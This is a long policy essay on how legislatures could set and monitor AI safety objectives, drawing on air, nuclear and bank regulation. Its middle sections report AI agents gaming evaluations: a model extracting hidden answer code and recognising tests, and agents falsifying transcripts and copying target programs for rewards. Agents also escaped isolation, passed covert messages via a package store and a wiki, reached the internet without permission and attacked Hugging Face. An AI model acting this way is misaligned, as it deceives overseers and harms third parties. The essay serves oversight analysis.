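The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. When industry groups challenged the agency's 1997 limits for ozone and fine particles, the Supreme Court ruled in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets such limits. Protecting public health is therefore their only aim.

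Excluding costs still left open how clean the air must be. Scientists had found no level of ozone that was clearly harmless to everyone, so the Act could be read strictly as requiring a limit of zero. A lower court had objected that the Act gave the agency no principle for choosing a higher limit. The Supreme Court disagreed. It interpreted "requisite" as sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that Congress does not have to specify "how much [of the regulated harm] is too much".

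The agency has since used the same words to justify quite different limits. Its main annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. New medical evidence explains much of the tightening, but evidence alone can't show how much remaining illness is acceptable.

An AI law modeled on the Clean Air Act would tell the regulator to protect the public from catastrophic risk and to ignore the benefits of risky models. That would be a single objective, and American courts would probably accept it. The regulator would still have to choose how much risk to allow, and that choice would matter more than it does for air. If only zero risk were acceptable, the regulator would have to ban frontier models.

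### Thresholds for AI, and whether anyone can estimate the risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. Governments at the summit said they would work on shared thresholds, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a highly capable system before building it, as physicists had considered before the first atomic test whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

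*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and size of harm, while a capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through producing a virus. The paper recommends using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, but not yet relying on risk thresholds to make decisions, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

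The main objection to any numerical level is that nobody can estimate these probabilities. Baker Botts notes that no reported incident has come close to $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, so there is no record of catastrophes to learn from. A clean record would also prove little. If developers had released 100 equally dangerous models without a disaster, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per model was below about 3 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 650 would take nearly 2,000 models without a disaster.

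Experts disagree too much to fill the gap. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, was 0.38 per cent, about one-eighth as high. Both groups may have changed their views since, but a disagreement that large would often be enough to reverse the result of a balancing test.

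Nuclear engineers once faced a similar objection. A large American study in 1975 estimated the probability of reactor accidents by working out which combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies would lead to a meltdown, and how often each part failed. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Regulators still use an improved version of the method. But pumps fail at measurable rates and don't behave differently during an inspection. A frontier model has no comparable list of parts, and people who misuse it will look for whatever its developer overlooked.

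Anyone who approves a model is treating its risk as low enough, even if they refuse to estimate it. A legislature could specify how to deal with the uncertainty, for example by requiring verifiers to use the highest probability that a reasonable expert would defend. In the earlier example, that would be 1 in 100, and the model would fail. This rule would be much clearer than the present test, but it would give the most pessimistic reasonable expert a great deal of power.

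Another option is to describe what a model has to withstand. Tucker has suggested something like this for banking. He wants elected politicians to decide how resilient the financial system should be and central bankers to turn that into detailed rules. A government can specify a severe recession that banks must survive without knowing how likely it is. Similarly, the NRC can't calculate the probability of a terrorist attack, so it describes the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to repel.

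An AI law could require that a small team with some biological training, a modest budget and six months of access to a model get no closer to making a pandemic virus than a similar team without access. Evaluators could run a safer version of this comparison with harmless organisms. Legislators would still be choosing how much risk to accept, because a more skilled team might succeed where this one failed, but they could understand the choice.

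Some proposals ban a capability outright, so nobody has to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. They define it as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Officials would still have to decide when a model had matched human performance, and they could easily disagree about one that was better than people at mathematics but worse at planning a holiday.

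## Whether anyone could tell if the objective is being met

Suppose a law did fix an acceptable level of risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Legislators would still have to find out whether the regulator was meeting it. They could look at three kinds of evidence:

- Outcomes, meaning the catastrophes that do or don't happen. A catastrophe would show legislators that something had gone badly wrong, but too late to prevent it.
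- Leading indicators, meaning measurements that tend to worsen before a disaster, such as what models can do or how often they escape their controls. These can warn legislators in time, provided they really are linked to the danger.
- Conduct, meaning whether developers and the regulator do what the rules require, such as testing a model before release or fixing a known fault by a deadline. This is the easiest to check, but people can follow every rule and still leave the risk too high.

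### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has never happened. If *n* years pass without the event, they can be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than about 3/*n* times a year on average. Suppose catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* reaches about 3, so at any higher rate, *n* years with no catastrophes would be very unlikely.

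Ten years without an AI catastrophe would therefore show only that the rate was below about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. A regulator that claimed to have kept the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support the claim this way. Nuclear regulators can gather evidence faster by pooling their records, because the world's 400 or so reactors add about 400 reactor-years of experience every year. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they use similar methods, so their records are not independent.

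The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes every few months. Suppose instead that the risk doubles each year as models improve. The total risk over ten years is then 1,023 times the first year's risk, and the eleventh year's risk alone is 1,024 times the first year's. Ten clean years would rule out only an average of more than three catastrophes in the eleventh year, which is almost no reassurance at all. (If safeguards improved faster than models did, the old record would be too pessimistic.)

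A catastrophe would be much more informative. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be only about 1 in 1,000. If one happened, legislators would have good reason to think the regulator had missed its target.

### What capability evaluations measure

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes one of the best-known leading indicators, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

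METR has too few long tasks for a legislature to use the time horizon as a trigger for stricter safeguards, for example once a model passed 24 hours. In January METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable, and METR doesn't measure every notable model.

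In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The 71-hour estimate had a 95 per cent range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust, so nobody could have used them to tell whether the model had passed a 24-hour limit.

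In March METR (2026) reported that correcting for another source of error, uncertainty in the length of its tasks, might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out a cut of 60 per cent or none at all. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

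Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so a model may behave differently in tests than in use. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. This is sensible practice, but it means the evaluation relied partly on what OpenAI told METR.

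Evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were running as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's scoring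 worked.

Nobody reported deaths, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so a count of catastrophes for that month would be zero. But the incident is important as a precursor, an event that could have become a disaster if more had gone wrong. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

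| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices activity of this kind in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and rebuilds the software store | OpenAI's security team |
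| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI has not yet noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role | The public |

These dates show how much the choice of indicator matters. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert that led it to investigate, but ten weeks after the first message. It rebuilt the software store in only about three days, but agents regained internet access the day it finished. A regulator that tracked how long faults took to correct would therefore also have to track how often they came back.

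Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had the evidence it needed, because one team had seen the message board in May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the board.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has analysed precursors since 1979. Plant operators must report certain failures and emergency shutdowns. For each serious report, analysts mark the failed parts as broken in a model of the plant, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed damage to the reactor's core. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

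In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC's analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the event one of the most serious accident precursors in decades.

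Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough accident rate. The first such study, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated between about 2 and 5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, whereas the large 1975 study of reactor accidents had estimated about 1 per 20,000 reactor-years. The industry replied that the new figure was far too high, and a few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of it. But the two sides could argue about particular events and safeguards, which is more productive than arguing about a clean record.

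The same arithmetic could in principle work for AI. If developers reported ten incidents in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having become a catastrophe, the estimated risk for that year would be about 1 in 100. Under the rule of three, it would take 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the annual risk was no higher than that.

The 1 in 1,000 probability is difficult to establish. The Hugging Face agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but OpenAI had not applied the same level of safeguards in the test. Its monitoring didn't stop the attack either. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a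 week before the alert, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. Nobody has failure rates for safeguards like these, so any probability would be largely a guess.

A regulator could instead use a coarser scale, such as the one an aviation working group published in 2010. For each incident, analysts judge how bad the most credible accident would have been and how effective the remaining barriers were. Those judgements place the incident in a risk category without a precise probability. The Hugging Face attack would presumably rank high on such a scale, and so might the unauthorised internet access in May, which happened six weeks before anyone was harmed.

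Precursor analysis works only if people can see the precursors. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, warned that this might be the last major warning shot. If models become better at hiding what they do, reported near misses could fall while the risk rises.

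### What outside auditors can establish

An auditor with access to a company's records can test claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A legislature could use a finding like this because it concerns a specific threshold set in advance.

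However, audits go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before the first post on the agents' message board at OpenAI.

An audit can also be limited by short timelines, unreliable tools and restrictions set by the company, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident was. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its plans for fixing the problem. METR itself thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and check whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months, according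 to The Decoder.

METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that affects any voluntary audit. While drafting its report, it knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would remove most of this pressure. The FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers this right and require them to describe any material limit on what they could see. The government could also order an extra assessment after an incident to check that the developer had made the recommended corrections.

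### Who sees the evidence

Much of the best evidence about frontier models reaches the public only if the developer agrees. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. It did redact material from METR's later investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog TheZvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

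Under its agreement with Anthropic for the review of automated research, METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. This compromise is useful because readers at least know when they are missing something important. But METR had already warned, in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, that people shouldn't treat such work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

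The bill before the House of Representatives would make reporting compulsory, but different people would see very different amounts.

| Evidence under the FRONTIER Act | Government officials | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Confidential report within 72 hours | Anonymised, aggregated report once a year | No report required |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Summary, normally every three months | No report required | No report required |
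| Yearly audit of the developer's safety plan | Copy of the report | Same as the public | Summary and redacted copy |
| Verifier's assessment | Full report | Same as the public | Summary and redacted copy |

Anonymity would be hard with so few developers. If the annual report described an attack by 700 agents, readers would know which company was involved, so officials would have to remove the details that made the incident worth studying. Congress also might not officially learn of a January incident until the following January, and by then the developer could have replaced the model several times.

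The 72-hour limit might not have helped in May 2026 either. It would start when a developer had good reason to believe a "critical safety incident" had occurred. The definition includes "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Staff who saw no need to stop an evaluation would probably not have thought they had lost control of a model. A list of reportable events, such as any unauthorised internet access, would work better because nobody would have to recognise an event as dangerous before reporting it.

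There is a good argument for keeping some reports confidential. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching an airport, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, but their warning never reached TWA. The American government then set up a confidential reporting system for pilots and others in aviation. The system is run by NASA, not the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports, and people who report an honest mistake usually avoid a penalty. Confidentiality works here partly because thousands of people contribute, which makes each one hard to identify.

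Developers don't always volunteer what they know. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

Other American plans would give the developer or the government even more control over what the public can see. H.R. 9363 would allow publication of what a developer shares only with the developer's consent, and the June 2026 executive order calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The National Law Review expects many questions about the order to remain publicly unanswered. Secrecy is useful here because publishing a detailed hacking test could help criminals and let developers train their models to pass it. Members of Congress with access to classified material could still check the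 results. That might satisfy Tucker's criterion on legislative oversight, but voters would have to trust the few people who had seen the evidence.

Even when an incident becomes public, legislators may depend on outsiders to explain it. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed its role in the attack ten weeks earlier.

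### Bank supervision and stress tests

Bank supervisors have faced this problem for much longer, and Tucker criticises their secrecy as a "trust us" regime. Money and Banking points out that evidence on financial resilience, unlike inflation figures, tends to be specific to one institution and therefore proprietary. The same is true of most evidence about AI models.

Silicon Valley Bank shows what this secrecy can hide. When it collapsed in March 2023, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve published this figure seven weeks after the collapse. If legislators had seen the number of unresolved warnings a year earlier, they could have asked why the bank was taking so long to fix the problems. But depositors might have seen it too and withdrawn their money, which is the usual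 argument for secrecy.

Stress tests made part of bank supervision public. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies estimated how much the 19 largest American bank groups would lose in a recession worse than forecasters expected. They published the scenario, the method and the result for each bank. The estimated losses came to about $600 billion over two years, and ten of the banks together needed about $75 billion more capital. Investors could compare these estimates with their own. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it, which reduced the danger of a panic.

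A published test can mislead if its scenario is poorly chosen. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Rising interest rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank before it had faced the Federal Reserve's annual test. A pass might have given false comfort, because the main scenario in 2022 assumed low rates.

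An AI regulator could adapt this approach by giving every large developer's model the same test and publishing the results by company. It could keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train for them, and delay publishing a dangerous weakness until the developer had fixed it. Legislators could then see which companies had passed and whether results were improving. They would also need to know roughly what the test covered, or the regulator could quietly make it easier.

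Tucker prefers a resilience standard for banks partly because outsiders can monitor it. He knows of no monitorable objective for smoothing the rise and fall of credit, which some people want central banks to do. For AI, it is likewise much easier to check whether a model's safeguards withstand a specified attack than whether the risk of catastrophe is low.

### When the measure replaces the aim

Any published test gives developers a reason to improve their score, and the multitask model predicts that other work will suffer. OpenAI found a small version of this problem in its own training. Axios reports that some models earned rewards by unintended methods, including one that copied the program it was supposed to recreate. Because the reward measured whether the model had produced the right answer, it encouraged any cheating that led to one.

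Incident counts could mislead a regulator in a similar way. If the regulator praised companies for reporting few incidents, they would have less reason to look for them. Training could also remove the visible signs of misbehaviour without removing the cause. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and shared them. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

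A rise in reported incidents could result from better monitoring, so legislators should be careful about treating it as failure. A regulator could test a company's monitors by planting harmless violations in its systems and counting how many they caught. A low number of real incidents would be more believable if the monitors caught 90 per cent of the planted violations than if they caught 20 per cent.

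Defenders of AI regulation can reply that governments often supervise work whose results they can't see. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called bodies that do such work "procedural organisations", because managers can observe what staff do but not whether it achieves its purpose. One of his examples is an army in peacetime. Legislators can check its training, equipment and readiness, even though they can't see whether it would win a war. An AI regulator could likewise show how many models it tested before release, how many faults were overdue for correction, and how quickly companies reported incidents.

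Conduct rules can also protect the evidence. OpenAI avoids penalising models for what they write in their step-by-step reasoning, so that they have less reason to hide their intentions. An auditor could check a company's training records to see whether it had followed this practice. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour.

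The weakness of this reply is that good conduct can be reduced to ticking boxes. On 27 June OpenAI had a monitoring tool in place, the tool raised an alert, and staff investigated it. An auditor with a checklist could have marked all three as satisfactory. The mistake was deciding that the evaluation could continue, and the auditor would have found it only by examining that decision.

Tucker's principles suggest a partial remedy, since they require an independent agency to publish data that lets outsiders check its forecasts. An AI regulator could predict, for example, that a new rule on isolating agents would halve the number of times they reached the internet without permission. Those events are frequent enough to count, so anyone could check within a year or two whether the prediction was right. If the regulator kept getting such predictions wrong, outsiders would have good reason to distrust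 its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, though correct predictions would not prove that this risk was below 1 in 10,000.

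## Ways to settle the trade-offs in the law, and the case for leaving them open

A legislature can settle the trade-off between safety and other aims in the law itself, or leave it to a minister or the regulator's officials. Suppose, for example, that 40 million people use an AI model, including doctors in several large hospitals. Testers find a way round its safeguards that would give a skilled person real help with a biological weapon. The developer needs six weeks to fix the fault, and the regulator has three choices in the meantime.

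| Decision for the six weeks | Added risk of a catastrophe | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | 1 in 20,000 | None |
| Block all questions about biology | 1 in 200,000 | $200 million |
| Suspend the model | Almost none | $4 billion |

For simplicity, assume that everyone accepts these figures. Governments do make such decisions, as Anthropic's suspended models showed in June 2026.

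### Six ways to draft the law

| Option | Who settles the trade-off | Who decides about the model | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first, with secondary aims | Legislature in part, officials for the rest | Regulator | The order of the aims; the regulator's reasons |
| Risk level in the statute | Legislature | Regulator | The level; the estimate of the model's risk |
| Remit letter | Minister | Regulator | The letter; the regulator's reasons |
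| Disclosed override | Regulator, unless a minister steps in | Regulator or minister | The minister's order and reasons |
| Separate bodies | Legislature, by choosing which body prevails | Safety body | Both bodies' arguments |
| Expert advice | Minister | Minister | The advice and the decision |

A regulator whose primary objective was safety could hardly leave the model running just to save its users money, but it could justify either suspending the model or blocking the questions. Suspension leaves the least risk, so a strict ranking of objectives would require it. If a risk of 1 in 200,000 counts as safe, however, a secondary growth objective would favour blocking the questions. The two choices differ by $3.8 billion, and officials would decide between them, much as British bank regulators do under their secondary objectives.

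If the legislature set the risk limit itself, at 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would only have to compare the model's risk with that limit. The outcome would still depend on how the law worded the limit. Leaving the model running would use up half of the year's allowance in six weeks, which is lawful under an annual limit if the risk over the rest of the year stays within the other half. If the law divided the same limit evenly between weeks, the risk would be more than four times too high, and the regulator would have to act.

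If the law sets a fixed risk level, people tend to argue about the risk estimate instead. Officials who wanted to suspend the model could estimate the risk of merely blocking questions at 1 in 50,000, which would exceed the weekly limit, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong.

A remit letter lets an elected minister set the acceptable level of risk and update it as the technology changes. The letter might tell the regulator to accept a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 from any one fault in order to keep a widely used model available. The regulator would then block the questions, and if a catastrophe followed, voters would know that the minister had accepted the risk. Ministers can avoid this accountability by asking for both growth and safety in general terms. They could also rewrite the letter on the day testers report a fault, which would turn general guidance into an instruction about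 one company. A law could prevent that by stopping changes to the letter from applying to cases already under way.

With a disclosed override, the regulator decides, but a minister can publicly reverse the decision. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, for example, lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it.

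Tucker's principles, as Money and Banking reprints them, also let an agency ask politicians for special approval to set aside one of its standards, but only in specific cases that need a political judgement. The agency must disclose the approval as soon as that is safe. In the example, a minister could let hospitals keep using the model even though the risk exceeded the legal level. The agency would have to wait until the developer had fixed the fault before announcing this, because attackers would otherwise learn that the fault existed.

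An override fails if ministers get their way privately instead, since a phone call to the regulator's head may leave no record. As The American Interest explains, Tucker wants politicians who disagree with an agency to object openly. Voters can then punish those who are only trying to escape a commitment.

Giving safety and promotion to separate bodies makes each body's job clearer. The safety body would decide about the model, and a business ministry could argue against suspension in public. The history of divided agencies gives only modest grounds for expecting better results. The law would still need to set a risk level, because a safety body that bears none of the $4 billion cost has little reason to prefer blocking questions to full suspension.

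Britain has tried leaving the decision to a politician advised by experts. In the mid-1990s the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, set interest rates after monthly meetings with the governor of the Bank of England, Eddie George, and the Treasury published the minutes some weeks later. In May 1995 George advised a rise and Clarke refused. The public could see that the decision was Clarke's, and the sharp rise in inflation that George had feared did not happen.

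In an AI version of this, experts would publish the three choices with a recommendation and a minister would pick one, so the public could see the political choice. But the minister may be thinking about an election. Many of the 40 million users are voters, and the catastrophe is very unlikely to happen before polling day.

A legislature can combine these options. The Bank of England has ranked objectives, an annual letter from the Treasury and an override.

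### Tucker's rules for agencies with several missions

Tucker accepts that some agencies will have more than one mission, as long as the missions are closely linked, work better together and each have a separate committee. Each mission must also meet his criteria for delegation, including the need for credible commitment, and have its own objectives and constraints. He wants a minority of members to serve on every committee, so that each committee knows what the others are debating and doing.

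Tucker cites the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006, as an example of the danger that one prominent mission will crowd out the rest. The Bank of England roughly follows the rules today, with separate committees for interest rates, financial stability and supervising firms, all chaired by the governor.

Promoting the AI industry would probably fail the test of credible commitment. Governments rarely struggle to keep promises to help a profitable industry, so they don't need an insulated agency to do it. Developers could reasonably want a different promise, that the next government won't suspend their models on a whim. A law can provide this by restricting when the regulator may suspend a model, without giving the regulator a second mission.

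Perhaps one agency should work to prevent both the theft and the misuse of models, since a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. But separate committees for the two missions are less useful when one decision affects both. If one committee wanted to suspend a model and the other wanted to keep it available to people defending computer networks, the law would still have to specify which committee decides.

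### The case for broad mandates

Some scholars think it is neither realistic nor necessary for politicians to settle so much in advance. Legislatures often can agree only on broad wording. A member who fears a catastrophe and a member who fears falling behind China can both vote for "safe and innovative AI", even if they wouldn't agree on a risk level. A bill that had to state that level as a number might not pass. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk", even though the ban didn't include a number.

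The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a democratic argument for broad laws in *Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (1985). Voters choose a president partly for the candidate's policies. When statutes are broad, a new president can change how agencies apply them, so an election can change policy even if Congress is deadlocked. A statute that fixed the acceptable level of risk in 2027 could still bind the government in 2035, even if voters had become far more or far less worried about AI.

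In *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992), Mark Seidenfeld argued that agencies are better placed than Congress or the courts to deliberate about the public interest. Members of Congress are under constant pressure from interest groups, and judges are remote from the public. Agency officials face less of that pressure than Congress, are less remote than judges, and also have expertise.

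The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that officials can't avoid reasoning about what a law's aims mean, because they can't apply those aims without making them specific. He wanted this reasoning to be public and democratic. In the example, a regulator that consulted hospitals might learn that a sudden suspension would itself kill patients. It would then have to decide whether "safety" includes those deaths, a question legislators may never have considered.

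Tony Prosser drew on the experience of British regulators in *The Regulatory Enterprise* (2010). In his account, they do much more than make markets efficient, because they also protect rights and social solidarity and give people a place to deliberate. He saw regulation as an enterprise they share with government, so a narrow mandate was not the only source of their legitimacy.

A regulator with a single safety objective could also do harm that falls outside that objective. It would get no credit for the $3.8 billion that users save if it blocks only the biology questions. It might prefer an industry of two or three large developers, because they are easier to inspect, and write rules that smaller developers couldn't afford to follow. Those few companies would then have more power over an important technology, and the regulator would have no duty to take that into account.

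Defenders of broad mandates rely heavily on procedure to hold officials accountable. An American agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft, consider the public's comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down the rule if the reasons are inadequate. This argument is good for rules that take a year to write but much weaker for suspending a model within days, when there is no time to consult anyone. A regulator could partly solve this by consulting in advance on when it would suspend models. Tucker also wants agencies to publish principles for how they will use their discretion, so the two sides agree on this.

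### Tucker's reply

Tucker thinks broad words let politicians avoid responsibility for a political choice. In The Regulatory Review, he argues that Congress has "powerful incentives" to delegate without setting clear goals. Politicians know that officials whom voters can't remove will have to set those goals instead. A member of Congress who had voted for "safe and innovative AI" could blame the regulator for disrupting hospitals if it suspended the model, or for being lax if a catastrophe happened.

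This is a fair description of politicians' incentives, but a broad mandate doesn't have to hide the choice. The regulator could announce that it had accepted a risk of 1 in 200,000 to save users $3.8 billion, which is more information than the public can find in most statutes. Regulators tend to leave out the crucial number, as the Prudential Regulation Authority did when it delayed its capital rules, but a law could require them to publish it.

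Even with full disclosure, unelected officials would have made the choice. Mashaw's argument answers this objection only if the president controls the agency, in which case Tucker has much less to object to. Tucker thinks the SEC is "rightly not fully insulated" because it has to trade off competing values. He is much more critical of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects American borrowers, because it was highly independent but had vague, conflicting aims. Tucker and Mashaw could both accept a broad mandate for an AI body inside a ministry.

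Seidenfeld and Prosser trust procedure more, and their arguments could also support a broad mandate for an independent body. But consultation is a doubtful substitute for politics when the risk is catastrophic. Most of the people who would die would never hear about the consultation, while developers and their large customers can afford to send detailed comments.

Tucker's standard may also be too demanding for legislatures. According to The American Interest, he admits that they almost always ignore the requirement to specify a clear goal. He offers his criteria as best practice, knowing that politicians will keep delegating without meeting them.

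### Rights as limits on the regulator

Growth can compete with safety as an objective, but rights work better as limits on how a regulator pursues safety. Suppose the regulator considers searching the conversations of all 40 million users to find out whether anyone has already exploited the fault. Officials could decide that safety outweighed privacy this time if privacy were one objective among several, but if it were a limit, they would need a warrant or other specific legal authority, however useful the search.

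Most rights aren't absolute, so judges need a test for restrictions on them. German and EU courts use proportionality. They ask whether a measure would help achieve a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would work just as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. The last question involves some weighing, so the line between a limit and an objective isn't perfectly sharp.

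In Tucker's version, an independent agency should interfere with individual rights no more than necessary to achieve its objective. In his 2018 lecture, he considered it disproportionate to cap how much home buyers in general may borrow relative to their income or the price of the home, because regulators have less invasive options. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should not cut off 40 million people from a model if blocking biology questions would make it safe enough.

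A judge can't decide whether suspension is more than necessary without knowing how much safety the law requires. If the limit for a single fault is 1 in 100,000, blocking the questions is enough and suspension is excessive, but if the limit is 1 in a million, only suspension meets it. A vague safety objective therefore weakens the protection of rights as well.

Tucker wants courts to scrutinize badly designed mandates more closely. He would have judges test whether a decision is proportionate when basic rights are at stake and the mandate meets his principles, and also examine the decision's merits when the mandate falls short. Under a vague AI law, judges would therefore help choose between the three courses of action, and many judges are also unelected.

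He also thinks independent agencies should not bring criminal prosecutions or impose ruinous fines. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At the maximum rate, a company with $60 million in annual revenue would owe more than a year's revenue within a week.

Prosser gives rights a larger role, as something regulators actively protect. This makes sense for a data protection authority, but in an AI safety body it would bring back the problem of unranked aims, which the EU's AI Act also has.

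### What American law requires

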